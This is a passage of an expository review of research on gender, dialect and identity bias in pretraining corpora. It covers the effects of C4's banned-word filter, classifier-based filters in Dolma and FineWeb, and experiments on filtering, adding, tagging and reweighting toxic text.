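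In *Detecting Gender Discrimination in Natural Language Processing*, a doctoral thesis at LMU Munich, Urchs (2025) argues that developers should improve the training text rather than correct the model after training. Urchs reached this conclusion after prompting an early version of ChatGPT in English and German, from a female, male or neutral perspective. The answers to neutral prompts had too many female characters, and the answers to gendered prompts overemphasized diversity. Urchs took this as a sign that developers had overcorrected the model after training.

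As a demonstration, Urchs built a gender-balanced version of 1.8 million articles from the German newspaper *taz*. A program deleted 279,772 articles that treated men and women very differently, for instance by quoting one gender directly more often or describing it more positively. It then deleted another 17,815 to bring the numbers of men and women closer together. The two steps removed about 16% of the articles. Urchs reports no model trained on the result, so the thesis does not test its own recommendation.

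The argument also has a gap, because over-correction after training does not show that debiasing the text before training will avoid the same problem. Görge and colleagues changed only the training text, and their models over-corrected too. One of them used female words in 85% of its gendered completions about stereotypically male jobs.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Steed and colleagues altered a pretrained model but not its pretraining text, so their experiments do not show that cleaning that text would be useless. No cleaning of the task data removed the association they found for "gay", which suggests that cleaner pretraining text could help. Their occupation results, however, mean that even a perfectly fair pretrained model can become a biased classifier when trained on biased biographies. The evidence supports reducing bias in both the pretraining text and the task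 data, and testing the finished system.

Some evidence also suggests that improvements can survive later training. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes a method of fine-tuning a model with an explicit penalty for bias, then fine-tuning it again on a new task without the penalty. The authors tested it on hate speech, toxicity, occupations and pronouns, and reported that the first stage can reduce bias in the final model. Steed and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results, because in both cases fine-tuning partly overwrites what the model had learned before.

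### Fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned existing models because pretraining new ones would have cost far too much, so their results are limited evidence about the effect of cleaning a pretraining corpus. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, while the team's fine-tuning text had 18.7 million, or roughly one token for every 800,000 of Meta's. Leaving a stereotype out of a small additional corpus does not remove it from a model already trained on many thousands of examples of it.

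The fine-tuning method adds to the problem. The team used low-rank adaptation, which freezes a model's existing parameters and trains a small set of new ones, about 42 million for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They chose it partly because it preserves what a model has already learned, which helps maintain general ability but makes unlearning harder.

Still, the size of the corpus can't explain everything, because the same fine-tuning more than doubled the share of female words in the largest model's completions about male jobs. If the standard tests measured the same association, they should have shown some of that shift. Görge and colleagues suspect that those tests measure different things and that a single overall score hides changes in opposite directions, as an average of the two halves of the job test would.

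A direct test would be to train models from scratch on the original and changed versions of a corpus, as the BabyLM experiment did with gender-swapped sentences. BabyLM models learn from at most 100 million words, so Small Heap's 50 million tokens would be enough to run the same kind of test on the versions Görge and colleagues have already made.

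## Filtering pretraining data: what is removed and what the model loses

The most common use of automatic labels is to delete flagged text before pretraining. Most of these filters target toxic or sexual content rather than social bias, but deleting text can change how a corpus represents social groups. Researchers have trained models from scratch on text filtered in different ways, so they know more about how filtering affects models than about how training on debiased corpora does.

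### C4 and its list of banned words

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, consists of English web pages from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its developers deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, which was originally made to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes slurs and "porn", but also "sex".

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version built without the list. Filtering with the list removed 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The deleted documents were on average about three times as long as the rest, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

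Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 documents that filtering had removed and grouped them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law or politics.

They also measured how strongly mentioning an identity was associated with a document's deletion. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association. In a sample of 50 documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual, and several of these were about subjects such as same-sex marriage. Most of the sample was therefore offensive or sexual text, which the list was meant to remove. Deleting pornography may even improve how a corpus portrays lesbians, but the list also deleted news and legal debates.

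The differences between dialects were larger. A word-based model trained on 60 million tweets assigned each document to its most likely dialect.

| Dialect assigned by the model | Documents deleted by the list | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African-American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

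A word list, rather than annotators, determined which documents were removed, so annotators' misreading of dialect can't explain this gap. This kind of filter removes a document containing a listed slur whether Black speakers are using the word in its reclaimed sense or someone is using it in a racist attack. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists to filter web text.

The list also left bias in the data. In C4, 73.2% of the positive or negative words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. A question-answering model built on T5, which was pretrained on C4, was also more favourable to Jewish people than to Arab people when it had to guess who was, for example, a bad driver. Dodge and colleagues did not show that the text in C4 caused the model's bias.

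### How far to trust the dialect figures

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the same dialect model on 12 open corpora and had three native speakers of African-American English check some of its decisions on C4. The annotators found features of the dialect in 45% of texts that the model rated 50% to 60% likely to be in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or names of rappers.

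The 42% deletion rate covers both real African-American English and web pages about hip hop. Before the word list was applied, about 15% of the documents that the model assigned to the dialect shared passages with hip hop lyrics, which probably contain more listed words than everyday writing. The deletion rate for ordinary writing in African-American English could therefore be well below 42%.

The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger. Deas and colleagues ran a second program that recognises 17 grammatical features of the dialect, and all 17 were less frequent after filtering with the list. Omission of "is", as in "he running", was the most frequent feature before filtering but much less prominent afterwards. The list therefore changed which forms of the dialect a model would be trained on, as well as how much of the dialect.

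Filtering removed some text that speakers of the dialect would not want a model to imitate. The annotators judged 28.9% of the filtered texts inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping, both smaller shares than in the unfiltered version. These figures are rough because the annotators hardly agreed on either question. Some of the remaining texts contained listed words disguised with asterisks or unusual spellings.

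Another check on C4 leaves it uncertain how much toxic text remains. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that a word list found toxic language in 0.01% of C4 documents, while a classifier found it in 5.75%. The classifier may have caught toxic text that contains no banned words. But it counted a document as toxic if it flagged any single sentence, so even a low error rate could inflate the total. In documents of 20 sentences, a false positive rate of 0.3% per sentence would flag about 5.75% of documents even if none were toxic.

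### What newer filters remove

Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) filtered Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, with classifiers instead of a list. They trained one classifier for hate and one for sexual content on Jigsaw's older collection of labelled Wikipedia comments. They deleted only the sentences that scored above a threshold and kept the rest of each document.

Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods of detecting toxicity discriminate against minority groups. They tested their own filter on posts from Reddit forums for different countries and found differences of less than 5%. This result is reassuring about national varieties of English, but the test did not cover African-American English.

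FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, filters toxic and unsafe content only by web address, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). This avoids judging pages by their wording but leaves in any toxic or unsafe text on sites that are not blocked. Its developers found that words such as "man" and "christian" were over-represented, and that words for religions often appeared in phrases about dating, such as "jewish singles".

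FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb containing 1.3 trillion tokens. Llama 3 scored 460,000 pages for educational value, and a small model trained on those scores selected pages from all of FineWeb. In Deas and colleagues' counts, the dialect model classified about 0.03% of FineWeb's documents as African-American English, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's. By this measure, selecting educational pages reduced the dialect's share about thirtyfold, far more than C4's banned-word filter did. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu was also worse at predicting tweets in African-American English than one trained on FineWeb.

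Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 gave lower average scores to web pages in African-American English than to pages in White-aligned English. However, they chose pages to which the dialect model gave a probability of at least 80%, and in that range their annotators had found African-American English in fewer than a third of the C4 texts they read. Average scores also don't show how many pages a developer would delete at a particular threshold.

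Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, instead counted mentions of real people. They linked about 128,000 names in each of five Common Crawl samples to a database that records gender and origin, then applied seven filters. These are the shares of mentions that five of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

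| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The first two filters removed women at about two to three times the rate of men, but the overall effect was small. C4's list reduced women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, so nearly all of the imbalance existed before filtering. Part of the difference in removal rates comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women. The last two filters removed more men, but they are poor substitutes for a toxicity filter. The Wikipedia-based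 filter kept about 90% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged.

A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reports much larger differences. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. Because these rates exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they don't measure how likely an ordinary sentence about each group is to be removed.

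Two linguistics students also read 500 of the audit's sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. The 88.5% figure overstates the usual share of false alarms by an unknown amount, because the researchers selected many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

Audits like these require open corpora. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers do not publish enough detail for others to reproduce their filtering, and that the reports for models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 do not mention a harm filter.

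### How unequal errors shrink a dialect

A filter can detect biased text equally well in two dialects and still reduce one dialect's share of the corpus. In an invented example, a corpus has a million documents, 95% in dialect A and 5% in dialect B. In both dialects, 2% of documents are biased and the filter catches 80% of those, but its false positive rate is 5% for A and 25% for B.

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
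|---|---|---|
| Documents before filtering | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Biased documents deleted | 15,200 | 800 |
| Unbiased documents deleted | 46,550 | 12,250 |
| Documents left | 888,250 | 36,950 |
| Share of the dialect deleted | 6.5% | 26.1% |
| Share of the corpus before filtering | 5 in 100 are not in A | 5.0% |
| Share of the corpus after filtering | 96.0% | 4.0% |

The filter reduces biased documents from 2% of the corpus to 0.4%. But 79% of the documents it deletes are harmless, and dialect B's share of the corpus falls by a fifth, although its writers are no more prejudiced than others.

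When a filter deletes whole documents, a small difference in its error rate per sentence can greatly change how many harmless documents it removes. If it deletes a document whenever it flags any sentence, and its errors are independent, it removes 18% of harmless 20-sentence documents at a false positive rate of 1% per sentence, and 64% at a rate of 5%. Deleting only the flagged sentences, as Dolma's developers did, avoids this but leaves gaps in the text.

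### Models trained on filtered text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 and the Pile, another open corpus. They started from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with its word list. For the toxicity experiments, they deleted documents that Perspective scored above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 (lenient) to 0.3 (strict). They also tried filtering with C4's word list and with an "inverse" filter that deleted the least toxic documents.

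They measured toxic output by having the models continue prompts and scoring the continuations with Perspective. They measured recognition by fine-tuning each model on labelled datasets, including the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and testing it on new texts. They measured general ability with question-answering tests. The table gives the average change relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

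| What the filter deleted | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 (inverse) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
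| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Documents with a listed word | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not reported |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, and the rate of toxic continuations for prompts about gender, race and religion fell from 3.9% to 1.2%. But the model became worse at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Its score fell from 91.2 to 89.4 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest test, which used hateful and harmless posts written to fool classifiers.

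Filtering with C4's word list deleted 21% of the text and reduced toxic output by about a quarter. Deleting documents with scores above 0.7 achieved nearly the same reduction but removed only 14% of the text.

Some of the losses may come from having less training text, as Longpre and colleagues point out for question answering. That can't be the whole explanation, because the inverse filter also deleted text but improved both recognition and question answering. Filtering did better in tests by Soldaini and colleagues, where Dolma's content filters improved a 1.2-billion-parameter model's score on HellaSwag, perhaps because they removed flagged sentences and not whole documents.

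A bigger problem is that Perspective was used both to filter the training data and to test the models. If it wrongly scores harmless sentences about gay people as toxic, the filter removes them, the model writes fewer of them, and the model's measured toxicity falls. The tests also did not measure whether the models relied on stereotypes expressed in polite language, so they can't show that filtering reduced social bias.

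### Adding toxic text on purpose

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining to make it behave better, and some toxic text in the pretraining data might make that later training more effective. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training models with about 1 billion parameters on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for extreme content. They trained two models on each mixture, keeping the amount of C4 constant and raising the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

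Li and colleagues propose that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some concepts overlap. In a tiny artificial model, they found that a rare feature overlapped more with others and became more distinct as they added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its representation may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing toxicity would damage those concepts too.

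They then corrected the models with methods that included a prompt instruction to be respectful, steering, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Steering finds the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxicity and pushes the activity away from them as the model writes. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100. "Loss" measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

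| Correction and training text | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None**, C4 only | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None, 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| **Instruction**, C4 only | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Instruction, 10% 4chan | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| **Weak steering**, C4 only | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering, 10% 4chan | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| **Medium steering**, C4 only | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
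| Medium steering, 10% 4chan | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| **Strong steering**, C4 only | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering, 10% 4chan | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| **DPO**, C4 only | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| DPO, 10% 4chan | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but after any of these corrections, the model trained with it was less toxic than the one trained on C4 alone. With steering, 10% 4chan text worked best, and larger amounts reduced the benefit.

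Some of the steering results look better than they are because steering at the same strength damaged the two models to different degrees. When the models had similar losses (2.85 and 2.88), the 4chan model scored 8.2 on the ToxiGen prompts, compared with 19.8 for the other model, but did slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing because the score on RealToxicityPrompts fell by more than half at almost the same loss, and developers commonly use DPO.

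Li and colleagues' work does not settle whether developers should filter toxic text, though they describe it as a definitive answer. Their models were small and trained on a tiny fraction of the text that large models receive. Adding a block of 4chan posts also differs from leaving scattered toxic pages in a web corpus. They measured toxicity with Perspective, as in the earlier experiments, so a corrected model could have stopped swearing at minorities while still repeating 4chan's stereotypes about them.

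### Deleting, tagging or reweighting

Deletion makes most sense when nobody can rely on correcting the model later. People may use a downloaded open model without further training, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that even well-intentioned fine-tuning can undo a correction. A model that was never good at producing abuse is then safer. The case is strongest for text that almost everyone would call abusive, where a strict threshold for deletion causes few false alarms.

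The case for filtering is weaker for milder text. Most social bias is not toxic enough for toxicity filters to catch, and some of their false alarms are text in dialect and pages about sexuality. Deletion also removes examples the model could have learned from if a developer later wants it to recognise prejudice, for instance to label the next corpus.

Tagging keeps toxic text in the training data but labels it as toxic. Shrimai Prabhumoye and others proposed two versions in 2023, one that adds a toxicity score to each text and one that adds a sentence saying whether the text is toxic. The user then begins each prompt with the tag for non-toxic text. In Li and colleagues' comparison, tagging reduced toxicity from 41.4 to between 19 and 22 on the ToxiGen prompts, but only from 31.2 to between 28 and 30 on RealToxicityPrompts.

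Stranisci and Hardmeier write that Llama 3's developers used a related approach, in which they detected toxic text without removing it and used the information later in development.

A wrong tag does less damage than a wrong deletion because the model still learns from the text. But if a classifier wrongly tags a quarter of the harmless writing in a dialect as toxic, the model may learn to associate the dialect with toxicity and avoid the dialect when prompted for non-toxic text. Tagging therefore also needs a reliable classifier, but a developer can correct the tags and retrain without collecting the text again.

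Reweighting changes how often each text appears in training. In the invented corpus above, a developer could use flagged documents a quarter as often instead of deleting them. Dialect B would then make up 4.3% of the text used in training, compared with 4.0% after deletion, but biased documents would make up 0.8% instead of 0.4%.

The developer could also delete the flagged documents and repeat the remaining documents in dialect B, showing each about 1.27 times as often, to restore the dialect's share to 5%. That requires knowing which documents are in the dialect, and the model that Dodge and Deas used for this was wrong about more than half of the texts that people checked. Repetition also wouldn't replace what the filter removed. If the remaining documents are the ones closest to standard English, as the loss of forms like "he running" suggests, the model would train on those more often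 but still on little of the rest of the dialect.
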